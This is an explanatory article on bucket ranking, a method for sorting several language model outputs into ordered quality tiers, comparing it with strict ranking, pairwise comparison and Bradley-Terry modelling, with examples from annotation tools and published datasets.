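# Bucket ranking for comparing several language model outputs

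## How bucket ranking works

Bucket ranking is a way of collecting judgements on language model outputs. An annotator reads a prompt and several outputs from one or more models, then sorts the outputs into a few ordered categories, called buckets, such as good, acceptable and bad. Some projects also ask the annotator to rank the outputs within each bucket. The annotator is usually a person, but can also be another language model.

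Several outputs answer the same prompt, and somebody has to decide which are better. Developers collect these judgements mainly to find out which of several models answers better and to get training data. For training, the judgements usually go into a reward model, which learns from them to score any output. Developers then use those scores to train the language model itself.

### Five ways to put the question

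The simplest approach is pairwise comparison, in which the annotator sees two outputs at a time and chooses the better one. In a strict ranking, the annotator sees all the outputs and orders them from best to worst, with no ties. In rating, the annotator scores each output separately on a scale, say from 1 to 7, and need not look at the others.

In best-worst scaling, the annotator sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks only the best and the worst instead of ordering them all. *Baby Bear* (2024), a paper on choosing scales for annotation, describes the method as a way to get relative rankings within a small set, but an expensive way to produce a single order over a large set.

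Bucket ranking, the fifth method, falls between ranking and rating. If the three buckets have fixed meanings and the annotator doesn't rank the outputs within each bucket, the finished data look exactly like ratings on a three-point scale. The process differs from rating because the annotator keeps all the outputs in view and can move one to another bucket after reading the rest.

For example, six outputs, A to F, answer a prompt that asks for two sentences on why the sea is salty. A and D are correct and the right length. B, E and F are correct but are too long or skip a step. C is wrong. An annotator using three buckets would put A and D in "good", B, E and F in "acceptable", and C in "bad".

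Now suppose the same annotator uses best-worst scaling on A, B, C and D. A and D seem equally good, but the method requires one best item, so the annotator picks A as the best and C as the worst. Those two choices order five of the six pairs, including A above D, although the annotator saw no difference between those two. They don't order B and D, although the annotator considers D good and B only acceptable.

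### The procedure step by step

The annotator first reads the prompt and works out what a good answer would need. Written instructions usually help by defining what counts as acceptable or by ranking the criteria (correctness before style, for instance). The annotator then reads the outputs in the order they appear on screen and drags each one into an initial bucket.

The annotator places A after seeing only A, but places F after seeing all six outputs. The third step is therefore to go back and revise the placements. The purpose of revision depends on how the buckets are defined. If they have fixed definitions, an excellent F is no reason to move B down. The annotator revises to correct mistakes, such as putting B in "good" when E has the same fault and is in "acceptable". If a bucket means only "better than the next one", revision consists entirely of comparing the outputs with each other.

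Some projects then require within-bucket ranking. The annotator compares only outputs in the same bucket, first A with D, then B, E and F with one another. C is alone in its bucket, so it needs no further ranking. If the annotator ranks A above D, and E above B above F, the complete order from best to worst is A, D, E, B, F, C. Project instructions must specify whether annotators may still leave ties at this stage, for example when A and D still seem equally good after a second look.

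The last step is to record the bucket of every output and, if the project required ranking within buckets, each output's place in its bucket. The record also needs to include whether the project required this ranking, because the data file alone may not show it.

### Named buckets and rank slots

The word "bucket" is used for two different things. One is a named bucket, which has a fixed meaning. An output belongs in "acceptable" if it fits the definition of acceptable, regardless of the other outputs, so a named bucket can stay empty. For example, if a model gives six answers to a chemistry question and all of them are wrong, the annotator puts all six in "bad". This doesn't rank any answer above another, but it does record that all of the model's answers were bad.

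A rank slot shows only that the outputs in it are better than those in the next slot. Toral and Way (2018) used such slots for a closely related task, ranking translations with ties, in *What Level of Quality can Neural Machine Translation Attain on Literary Text?* Two native Catalan speakers read sentences from three English novels, with three translations of each sentence, one by a professional translator and two by machine translation systems. They marked every translation Rank 1, Rank 2 or Rank 3. The instructions told them to give equal translations the same rank and to "use the highest rank possible", so two equally good translations and a worse one are ranked 1, 1, 2, never 2, 2, 3. Three equally good translations all get Rank 1, and so do three equally bad ones.

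An annotator using rank slots cannot record the difference between a prompt with four good outputs and two acceptable ones and a prompt with four acceptable outputs and two bad ones. In both cases, four outputs go in the first slot and two in the second. With buckets named "good", "acceptable" and "bad", the annotator would use the first two buckets for one prompt and the last two for the other.

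Rank slots have the advantage of recording finer distinctions. An annotator who finds E slightly better than B can put them in adjacent slots, whereas three named buckets leave no room for that opinion unless the project adds ranking within buckets. With six slots for six outputs, every output can have its own level, but with five slots, at least two outputs must share one.

Some designs also fix how many items each bucket must hold. Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*: performance appraisal and Q methodology, a research method in which participants sort items into ordered piles of prescribed size. Applying such a rule to language model outputs would effectively turn named buckets into ranks. For example, a "bad" bucket that had to hold exactly one output would mean "last".

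In either kind of bucket, B and E may be together because the annotator compared them and found them equally good, or because the annotator stopped at "both acceptable" and never asked which was better. Romano and colleagues, who study the statistics of combining many judges' rankings, distinguish these cases. They use "tie" to mean genuine indifference, which they call, in a phrase from earlier work, a "positive statement of agreement". Their example of the other case is a respondent who picks the three most trusted sources out of seven. This ranks each of the three above each of the other four, but the respondent has given no opinion on the order of those four: "their tie is a consequence of the coding, not a judgement". In one coding scheme they discuss, a tied pair counts 1 in both directions and a pair the judge left unranked counts 0.

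A bucket ranking project has to specify in its instructions whether outputs in the same bucket count as ties, since nobody can recover the annotator's intention afterwards. In the A-to-F example, they do count as ties, meaning that the annotator saw no difference between them on a scale of good, acceptable and bad.

### Label Studio and Potato

Label Studio, an annotation tool from HumanSignal, supports both strict ranking and buckets, and HumanSignal's *Ranker* documentation shows how to configure each. The project designer writes a short file in which a List element holds the outputs and a Ranker element makes the list draggable. With only these elements, the annotator gets a single column and produces a strict ranking. If the designer nests Bucket elements inside the Ranker, the annotator gets a column for each bucket. HumanSignal's help pages mention evaluating language model responses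 as one use of the component.

The tool saves one array per bucket. With buckets for good, acceptable and bad, the central part of the record for the example would look like this:

`{"good": ["A", "D"], "acceptable": ["E", "B", "F"], "bad": ["C"]}`

Anyone who reads such a file needs to know whether the order of outputs within a bucket is a ranking, because an array has an order either way. In HumanSignal's *LLM Ranker*, a ready-made template for comparing model outputs, annotators rank the items within each bucket, so E, B, F can stand for a within-bucket ranking. But an annotator who was only sorting outputs into buckets could leave them in the same order, and the file would look the same.

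The software also has no built-in rule that "good" is better than "acceptable". The order comes from the buckets' names and what the designer meant by them. The template's own example has buckets for relevant results and for biased results, which are not two levels of one scale, since an answer can be both. That example is a sorting task with ranking inside the categories. A designer who wants bucket ranking as described here has to supply names that form an order.

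By default, Label Studio keeps outputs that the annotator never moved in a separate array under an underscore, which marks them as unsorted. A designer can instead make one bucket the default, and every untouched item then goes there. In HumanSignal's example, the default is the bucket for the best results. That may be harmless for a web search task, but in a comparison of model outputs it would rank an output the annotator overlooked among the best, so leaving the default off seems safer. Label Studio exports an empty bucket as an empty array, so a project can tell from the file when no output for a prompt was rated good.

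Potato, another annotation tool, handles ties without buckets. According to Potato's *Ranking / Drag-and-Drop* documentation, the annotator drags the items in one vertical list into order, typically three to eight of them. The annotator can group equally good items only if the designer turns on the `allow_ties` option, which is off by default. Potato stores the result as a line of text with commas between levels and equals signs between tied items, so the A-to-F example becomes `A=D,B=E=F,C`. The levels show only relative order, so the line would be identical if A and D were mediocre and the rest worse. The format also can't represent an empty level.

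### Numbering tied outputs

Tools and papers differ in how they number the levels when outputs tie. In Potato, the line `B,D=A,C` means that B is first, D and A are tied for second, and C is fourth. This is competition numbering, in which an item's rank is one more than the number of items above it, so a tie leaves a gap. Olympic medals follow the same rule, so when two athletes tie for gold, the next medal is a bronze.

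Dense numbering leaves no gaps. The item after a tie takes the very next number, however many items share the tie. The 1, 1, 2 of Toral and Way is dense, where competition numbering would give 1, 1, 3. A further option is the fractional rank, or mid-rank, which gives tied items the average of the places they occupy between them. *Two characterizations of the dense rank* (2023) sets the three side by side and notes that theorists have paid less attention to the dense version than to the other two. For the A-to-F example they give:

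| Numbering | A | D | B | E | F | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Dense | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Fractional | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Dense ranks can remove the gaps that empty rank slots leave in the data. For example, an annotator might put five outputs into slots 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, leaving slot 3 empty. Dense ranking replaces each slot number with its position in the list of slot numbers in use (1, 2, 4, 5), so the outputs get ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. This loses no information, because an empty slot has no meaning. Competition ranking gives the same numbers here, because the two systems differ only when an output is ranked below a tie.

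Dense renumbering can mislead readers when the buckets are named. Suppose 1 means good, 2 means acceptable and 3 means bad, and an annotator rates two outputs good and one bad. The codes are 1, 1, 3. Dense renumbering changes them to 1, 1, 2, so anyone who still reads the numbers as levels will think the bad output is acceptable.

Numbering also matters when an analyst averages ranks over many prompts. The same judgement gives C a rank of 6 in two rows of the table and 3 in the other. Only fractional ranks for six outputs always add up to 21, however many ties there are. The numbering does not affect the order of any pair. Toral and Way reduced their annotations to pairs, recording whether the first translation ranked higher than, lower than or equal to the second. The annotators ranked the two machine translation systems equal in between 27.8% and 39.4% of cases, depending on the novel.

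### Other names for the same order

"Bucket ranking" has no settled meaning in research. Practitioners use it for the annotation procedure, while Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, use it for a way of summarising strict rankings that many people have already given. They worry that a strict consensus is fragile. In their four-item example, an attacker who changes less than 5% of the distribution of rankings can reverse more than half of the item pairs in the consensus. To address this, their algorithm merges similar items into one bucket, so the consensus may contain ties. No annotator sorts items into buckets in this method, so the paper's results are not evidence about the annotation procedure.

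The two uses share a mathematical object, which mathematicians call a weak order or a bucket order. *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings* (Bansal and Fernández-Baca, 2008) defines a bucket order as "a linear order with ties". Its definition divides the items into non-empty sets B₁, B₂ and so on up to B_b. Item x comes before item y exactly when x's set has a lower number than y's. Two items in the same set are tied.

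In that definition, buckets cannot be empty and have numbers but no meanings, so a bucket order describes rank slots. An analyst can convert named buckets into a bucket order by dropping the names and the empty buckets, but this loses the information about absolute quality.

Bansal and Fernández-Baca take their terms from Ronald Fagin and co-authors, who came to the subject from databases. Sorting a large table by a field with few distinct values produces a ranking with many ties, and *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* presents ways to measure how far apart two such rankings are. For example, if hotels are scored from 0 to 5, those with the same score form a bucket. Separate ratings therefore also produce a bucket order, even if the rater never compared two hotels.

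Fagin and co-authors use the term "partial rankings", which can mislead because it suggests that some items are missing. *A consensus set for the aggregation of partial rankings* (2025) gives "complete ranking with ties" as a synonym. It also writes the example compactly as A,D|B,E,F|C, with commas between items in the same bucket and bars between buckets. Terminology still varies. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) uses "weak order" in its title but cites many papers on "bucket orders".

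### Pairs and possible answers

Six outputs make 15 pairs. In A,D|B,E,F|C, the two good outputs each beat the three acceptable ones, which gives six ordered pairs. All five also beat C, which gives another five. The placement orders 11 pairs and leaves 4 tied: A with D, B with E, B with F, and E with F.

Ordering the outputs inside each bucket settles those 4 pairs. Goibert and colleagues call a strict ranking compatible with a bucket order if it breaks the ties without reversing any pair the buckets already order. A and D can go in 2 orders and B, E and F in 6, so 12 strict rankings are compatible with this placement, and within-bucket ranking picks one of them.

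The more evenly the outputs are spread across the buckets, the more pairs are ordered and the fewer are tied. A bucket with k outputs contains k(k − 1)/2 tied pairs. With six outputs and three buckets, the minimum is 3 tied pairs, reached when each bucket holds two outputs. If all six outputs are acceptable, they share a bucket, so all 15 pairs are tied and only within-bucket ranking can order them.

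The methods also differ in how many distinct answers an annotator could give. For a strict ranking of six outputs the number is 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720. For orders with ties, Romano and colleagues state the general formula: for each possible number of buckets b, take the number of ways to divide the items into b non-empty groups, multiply by the b! ways to put the groups in order, and add up the results. Mathematicians call the totals ordered Bell numbers or Fubini numbers. For six outputs the sum runs as follows:

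| Levels in use | Ways to group six outputs | Ways to order the groups | Orders with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 3 | 90 | 6 | 540 |
| 4 | 65 | 24 | 1,560 |
| 5 | 15 | 120 | 1,800 |
| 6 | 1 | 720 | 720 |
| Total | | | 4,683 |

The last row before the total contains the 720 strict rankings, in which no two outputs share a level. An interface with only five rank slots rules them out and leaves 3,963 possible answers.

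With three named buckets, each of the six outputs can go in any bucket, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible placements, the same number as a three-point rating scale. Strict ranking allows a similar number, 720, but it orders all 15 pairs without showing whether any output is good, while placement in named buckets shows roughly how good each output is and leaves some pairs tied. If the analyst ignores the bucket names, the 729 placements reduce to 603 different orders (the first three rows of the table), because some placements that use only one or two buckets differ only in which buckets they use. If the project fixes the bucket sizes in advance at two, three and one, only 60 placements are possible.

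Ranking outputs within each bucket greatly increases the number of possible answers. Six outputs can be ordered in 720 ways. Two dividers, one where good ends and one where acceptable ends, can then be placed in 28 ways, counting those that leave a bucket empty. This gives 720 × 28 = 20,160 possible answers, or 87,135 if the annotator may also leave ties inside a bucket.

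## The case for bucket ranking

Bucket ranking is useful because some comparisons are much harder than others. Anyone who knows why the sea is salty can quickly see that output C is wrong and A is right. Deciding whether B is slightly better than E takes longer, and the answer may not be very useful. Sorting the outputs into good, acceptable and bad settles the easy comparisons. The annotator then makes the harder comparisons only between outputs in the same bucket, or skips them if the project doesn't need fine distinctions.

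### Easy decisions first

Measured only by the number of decisions, bucket ranking saves less than it seems to. Comparing every pair of six outputs takes 15 comparisons. In the A-to-F example, bucket ranking takes six placements and four comparisons inside the buckets, ten decisions in all. But strict ranking doesn't need all 15 comparisons. An annotator who has put A above E and E above B can skip comparing A with B, and the most efficient sorting method never needs more than ten comparisons for six items. With nine outputs spread evenly over three buckets, the annotator makes nine placements and at most nine comparisons, for a maximum of 18 decisions, while the most efficient strict ranking takes at most 19.

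The advantage may instead come from placements being easier than the comparisons they replace, because the annotator needs to keep only one output and a definition in mind. This is plausible for named buckets, but less so for rank slots, where every placement is a comparison with the other outputs. The annotator could also save effort by skipping the ranking within buckets, which leaves six decisions in the example. If all six outputs land in the same bucket, the annotator has made six placements and still has the whole ranking to do, so there is no advantage.

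Some recent training methods reduce the work of judging in the same way when the judge is a language model. In *RankBuffer* (2026), the judge first places each output among a few reference outputs, already ordered from worst to best. It then ranks only the outputs that landed in the same gap. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) starts with an even coarser split, in which a verifier removes the outputs that fail its check. A model judge then reads all the remaining outputs together and sorts them into ordered tiers, with ties allowed.

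### Ties without a coin toss

Strict ranking makes the annotator put A above D or D above A even if the two seem equally good. A guess of "A above D" then looks the same in the record as "A above C", where A is correct and C is wrong. If annotators guess differently, the analyst sees disagreement between people who had the same opinion.

Annotators often mark ties when a project allows them. In a pairwise comparison study from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators marked the two answers as equally good in 39 of 96 cases. That share is close to the upper end of the range Toral and Way found for their two machine translation systems.

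Some evidence also suggests that small preferences don't last. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their pairwise comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same output both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. Ten people is a small sample, but the result is consistent with many fine distinctions being close to guesses.

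Different people also struggle to agree on one order. Wang, Zheng and colleagues give this as their reason in *Rescue* for training on a partial order of candidate answers instead of a complete one. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked long research reports and discussed any differences. The project discarded cases where they still couldn't agree, on the grounds that each report might have its own advantages "without a clear winner". Placing those reports in a shared tier would have kept the cases in the data.

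The guidelines in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) tell annotators to use the tie option "very, very rarely", presumably because annotators who can always choose a tie may stop looking for differences. Bucket ranking carries the same risk, since leaving two outputs in one bucket takes no effort.

### Whether the best output is good enough

Unlike a ranking alone, named buckets record how often a model produced nothing good, which a developer will want to know when deciding whether to release it.

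Other projects get this information by adding a separate step. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each response on minimum requirements such as safety and factual grounding, then compare the responses side by side. A response can win the comparison and still fail the requirements. This argument favours named buckets over strict ranking and pairwise comparison, but not over ratings, which also measure quality. It doesn't support rank slots.

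### Piles of statements and cards

Psychologists had people sort items into ordered piles long before language models existed. In *The Measurement of Attitude* (1929), Louis Thurstone and Ernest Chave had 300 people sort 130 statements about the church into 11 piles, from most favourable to most hostile. Comparing every pair of statements would have taken each person 8,385 judgements. The method was called "equal-appearing intervals" because the sorters were to treat the steps between neighbouring piles as equal. Each statement's score was its median position, and the researchers dropped statements that different people put in very different piles.

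The Q-sort, which William Stephenson developed from the 1930s, is the sorting task in Q methodology. Participants sort cards, usually with a statement on each, by how well each card fits their own view. The usual advice is to make three rough piles first (agree, disagree and neither) and then spread each over several finer piles. This is nearly the same sequence as bucket ranking followed by ranking within the buckets.

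The sequence of decisions carries over to long texts, but most of the reduction in work does not. Thurstone's sorters had many short items, so they avoided thousands of judgements by not comparing pairs, while a project with six outputs per prompt has only 15 pairs to avoid. A sorter can also reread a one-sentence card at a glance before moving it, whereas moving a 500-word answer to another bucket may mean reading it again.

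Supporters of a small number of buckets can also point to George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller reviewed experiments in which people judged the level of one simple stimulus at a time. They could reliably identify about six pitches, five levels of loudness or four concentrations of salt. On this view, annotators cannot consistently make the distinctions that a 100-point scale requires.

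Miller's limit applies to stimuli that vary in a single respect. When tones varied in six respects, listeners could identify about 150 different ones. Texts vary in accuracy, length, tone and much else, so seven is not a limit on how many quality levels a reader can tell apart. People still seem to judge texts more finely when they compare two directly than when they label each one alone. That fits a design that uses a few levels for absolute judgements and direct comparison for finer distinctions.

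*MegaWika 2* (2025) offers more recent evidence on text, though from model annotators. Language models graded how usable web pages were as sources, and their grades sometimes, but not always, matched human labels substantially better on a three-level scale than on a five-level one. The test did not involve comparing several answers to one prompt.

### InstructGPT and ImageReward

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human judgements, is the best-known project to use something close to bucket ranking. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors as labellers, who first scored each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts. The labellers then ranked all the outputs for the prompt, with ties "encouraged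 in cases where two outputs seem to be of similar quality".

Each prompt in the reward model data came with 4 to 9 outputs, "to speed up comparison collection". Four outputs form 6 pairs and nine form 36, so a labeller who reads nine texts can supply as many comparisons as one who reads 36 separate pairs. This is a good reason to show many outputs together, but a strict ranking would have provided the same benefit.

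The published screenshot of the ranking page has columns from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)". These are rank slots rather than named buckets, and labellers recorded absolute quality in the 1-to-7 scores. If the page also had only five columns when labellers ranked nine outputs, some ties were unavoidable. Labellers ranked all the outputs, not just those with equal scores, so they made the coarse distinctions twice.

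Under the instructions for the final evaluations, a tie can mean "I can't tell" as well as "equally good". If two outputs were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labellers had to rank lower the one more likely to hurt the user. If they couldn't tell which that was, they had to mark the two as tied.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a very similar procedure for images generated from text prompts. Annotators rated each image on three seven-point scales, for overall quality, match with the prompt, and fidelity. They then dragged the 4 to 9 images for each prompt into five slots, from best to worst. In two months they produced valid annotations for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 ordered pairs.

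The project allowed ties when two images were hard to tell apart, but it allowed at most two images per slot, "to enforce distinguishing different qualities". Nine images fit into five slots only as four pairs and a single image, so every set of nine has exactly 4 tied pairs and 32 ordered ones, whatever the annotator thinks of the images. If three images are equally good, the annotator has to pick one arbitrarily to put in a different slot, which records two preferences the annotator doesn't have.

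### Scores first, comparisons second

The closest match to bucket ranking of text comes from *Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a project on reward models for Chinese. Annotators scored each response from 0 to 5 against written definitions. The scores fall into three named groups: poor (0 and 1), average (2 and 3) and excellent (4 and 5). A response scored 0 has no practical value, one scored 3 basically meets the user's needs, and one scored 5 is usable without changes.

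When responses had the same score, the annotators made "bucket-wise pairwise comparisons" and marked one response as better or the two as the same. They then combined the results into a ranking such as A>C>B=D>E and checked it against the scores. The annotators used detailed criteria for scoring, but only overall preference for comparisons within a bucket. This seems sensible, because responses with the same score are already tied on the criteria.

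The project split the five responses to each prompt into five overlapping sets of three and gave the sets to different annotators, so no annotator had to order all five at once. An algorithm then combined the results. If the judgements formed a loop, with A above B, B above C and C above A, the algorithm merged the three into a tie. Some ties in the finished benchmark therefore come from conflicting judgements rather than from anyone judging the responses equal.

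Tiered ranking is most developed in image projects. *SpatialReward* (2026), a paper on a reward model for image editing, also presents a benchmark for testing such models, in which five annotators rated each edited image Good, Medium or Poor and settled the label by majority vote with discussion. Images within the same tier were then ordered by their scores on two narrower qualities, so nobody had to compare them directly.

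*EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used unnamed tiers. Two experts discussed five edited images and agreed on an order such as 3|12|45, where image 3 is best, images 1 and 2 tie for second, and images 4 and 5 tie for last. Eight of the ten pairs in that order have a winner. The project dropped the two tied pairs, so the experts never had to invent a preference.

These examples show that the design appeals to many teams, but an annotator can take in five images almost at once, unlike five long answers.

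### Arbitrary edges

The most obvious objection to buckets is that somebody has to decide where "acceptable" ends and "good" begins. Outputs of nearly the same quality can fall into different buckets, and the ranking ignores any differences within a bucket. In the annotation for *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a language model scored each response on several qualities, and cut-offs on the average score sorted the responses into good, normal and bad. People then moved incorrect responses down to bad. Correctness is a meaningful basis for a boundary, but the cut-offs on the average could just as well have been slightly higher or lower.

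*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for images and two steps meant to reduce it. First, annotators were given 15 to 20 graded examples for each of five levels, so that they could place a new image with the examples it most resembled. They then compared images with the same prompt and level, and moved those they could tell apart up or down by half a point. The second step recovers differences within a level but can blur differences between levels, since an image moved up from 4 and one moved down from 5 both end at 4.5.

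Ranking within buckets also cannot correct an output that is in the wrong bucket, because it never compares outputs from different buckets. An annotator can check each boundary between buckets with one more comparison, between the lowest output in one bucket and the highest in the next. In the A-to-F example, those pairs are D with E and F with C, so the check adds only two comparisons.

Methods without named buckets also have boundaries if they allow ties, because they need a threshold for when a difference is big enough to count. In the pairwise comparisons for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the annotators' disagreements were between a tie and a definite preference, rather than over which answer was better. A strict ranking avoids this threshold, but it forces an arbitrary choice between answers that seem equally good.

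### The crowded middle

Another objection is that a cautious annotator will put almost everything in "acceptable", which would waste much of the work. Suppose each output has a 10% chance of going into "good", 80% into "acceptable" and 10% into "bad". Two outputs then share a bucket 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), so about 10 of the 15 pairs in a set of six are tied on average. If all three buckets are equally likely, an average of 5 pairs are tied.

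The danger is real in principle but not inevitable. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, annotators separately rated effort, evidence and grounding from 1 to 5. After a quarter of the work, the votes had clustered at 1 and 5. These qualities are fairly specific, and it may be easier to give a firm answer about whether a question rests on evidence than about whether it is good overall.

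A full middle bucket may also be correct. Six outputs from the same model are often about equally good, and an annotator who spreads them out to look decisive would add noise. The bucket counts alone can't show whether a full middle bucket is correct. The project needs to include some outputs of known quality to check whether annotators also put clearly good and clearly bad ones in the middle.

Projects have several ways to discourage overuse of a single bucket. Thurstone and Chave left out sorters who had put 30 or more of the 130 statements in one pile, on the assumption that they had been careless. ImageReward allows at most two images per slot, which prevents crowding but also forbids honest three-way ties. Cheems has six scores and no exact midpoint, so an annotator has to choose between "below average" and "moderate" for a middling output. Ranking within buckets is the least restrictive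 method, since annotators can put as many outputs in a bucket as they like and then order them, but it takes more work the fuller the bucket is.

### Long outputs

Bucket ranking depends on the annotator being able to keep all the outputs in view and in mind. Six answers of 500 words each come to 3,000 words, and by the last one the annotator may remember little of the first except its bucket. Professional work products are even harder to compare. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts ranked two or more deliverables, such as reports and spreadsheets, for tasks with up to 17 reference files, and a single comparison took over an hour on average.

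Named buckets ought to suffer less from this than strict ranking, because the bucket records what the annotator thought of the output. Exam grading uses the same idea. The official criteria for the Thai bar exam have eight tiers, each with a range of scores, and *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) also gives these criteria to model judges. The judge picks the tier that fits the essay best and then a score within it. The decisions go from coarse to fine, but the judge grades each essay without comparing it to others. With very long outputs, annotators doing bucket ranking probably end up rating each output separately too, whatever the interface looks like.

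### Do annotators find it practical?

Much of the support for this claim is testimony, often from people who make annotation tools. In *Introducing Ranker for Fine-Tuning LLMs, Generative AI Templates, UI Improvements*, HumanSignal says its ranking tool is intuitive and gives more nuanced feedback than a yes/no judgement, but it offers no measurements. Potato's documentation says annotators find it tiring to rank six or more items in full, but it recommends best-worst scaling rather than buckets. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, offers slightly better evidence. Its annotators scored two outputs separately, then compared them on a five-point scale, with a tie in the middle and "much better" at either end. The finer scale reportedly made them more confident in their preferences but did not change which models came out ahead. This supports grading before comparing,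 but only for two outputs at a time.

In the projects described above, teams with substantial budgets chose these designs and finished large datasets with them, which shows that the designs are feasible. It doesn't show that another method would have been worse. The teams' choices also aren't independent, since Xu and colleagues knew and cited the InstructGPT work. Luo and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of annotators who discussed their judgments and annotators who worked alone, but they didn't test tiers against another way of judging.

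The only direct measurement of annotators' opinions is a voluntary, anonymous survey of the InstructGPT labellers. Of the 19 who replied, 18 agreed or strongly agreed that the task was enjoyable and engaging. Six agreed that it was repetitive, six were neutral and seven disagreed. All 19 found the instructions clear and were glad to have done the work. Ouyang and colleagues didn't ask them to compare ranking with any other method, and labellers who disliked the job may have been less likely to answer. The task also included scoring every output and answering the yes/no questions, so labellers who said they enjoyed it may not have been thinking of the ranking.

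## The case for pairwise comparison and strict ranking

Annotators who can put similar outputs in the same bucket may miss small differences between them. Pairwise comparison without ties and strict ranking require annotators to decide which output is better.

### A question without a scale

In a pairwise comparison, the annotator only has to say which of two outputs is better, without learning where "acceptable" ends. A strict annotator and a lenient one can give the same answer even if they would put the outputs in different buckets. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) traces the method back to Thurstone, who also used the 11 piles. It notes that people often consider relative judgements less subjective and more consistent than absolute ones, a claim that can be tested by measuring agreement.

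*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training from human feedback, notes that annotators who rate each output alone have trouble separating outputs of similar quality. This objection applies less to bucket ranking, because the annotator sees all the outputs together.

Many projects ask raters which output is better and by how much. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes graded scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", some with a tie in the middle. Developers usually reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training.

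Grades bring back a scale that annotators have to learn. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), over 6,400 annotators compared about 40,000 pairs of responses, rating one side "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Judgements on general, scientific and coding prompts clustered around "better", while those on multilingual prompts clustered near the midpoint between the two responses. The multilingual annotators worked for a different vendor. The researchers suspect that the vendor for the other prompts trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give firmer judgements, although easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference.

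### The Bradley-Terry model

Pairwise choices also fit a simple statistical model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each output i a positive strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose annotators chose A over B in 20 of 30 comparisons and B over C in 30 of 40. Strengths of 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C reproduce both results, since 6/(6 + 3) is two thirds and 3/(3 + 1) is three quarters. The model predicts that A beats C with probability 6/(6 + 1), about 86%, although no annotator compared the two.

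The model's main attraction is that it lets an analyst turn scattered comparisons into one score for every output. But strengths of 60, 30 and 10 would give the same predictions, so the scores show how far A is ahead of B, not whether either is good.

A reward model's score is the logarithm of the strength, so the probability depends only on the difference between two scores. In training, each comparison adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave the annotator's choice. If the model gives A a two-thirds chance against B, the penalty is 0.41 if the annotator chose A and 1.10 if they chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

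The Elo ratings on many model leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry formula, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Elo ratings are usually updated after every comparison, so the order of the comparisons can change the result. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons at once removes this dependence. In two of the experiments by Boubdir and colleagues, Elo scores from a random 30% of the prompts put the wrong model ahead. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) calls pairwise ranking the state of the art for evaluating human preferences, but also reports inconsistent rankings from Elo.

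The good fit is a reason to collect comparisons, but not to show annotators only two outputs at a time. The bucket ranking A,D|B,E,F|C also gives the model 11 ordered pairs. The basic formula can't use its 4 ties, but extended models can. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert observes that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings, but calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law".

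### More prompts or more outputs

An annotator with time to read 900 outputs could compare two outputs for each of 450 prompts or strictly rank nine outputs for each of 100 prompts. Pairwise comparison would give 450 comparisons, and strict ranking would give 3,600. Supporters of pairwise comparison argue that a reward model learns more from the wider range of prompts.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives prompt diversity as the main reason for using pairs. Annotators wrote a prompt, then chose between two responses from different versions of the model. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons this way. The report does not present greater prompt diversity as a finding, and it leaves other strategies for future work.

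InstructGPT provides some evidence that comparisons from the same prompt are less useful than comparisons from different prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, their reward model overfitted after a single pass, because the pairs from each ranking were highly correlated. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their penalties. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives another reason for averaging. Without it, a prompt with nine outputs would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it produces 36 pairs instead of 6.

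*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated a related choice for the test sets used to evaluate reward models, fixing the number of pairwise comparisons and varying the number of responses per prompt. More responses per prompt made the test better at predicting how well a reward model would pick the best of several outputs, but this benefit faded quickly when the number of comparisons was small. When the reward model was used for reinforcement learning, more responses brought no significant advantage. The simulation did not account for the work of reading prompts, which real annotators have to do.

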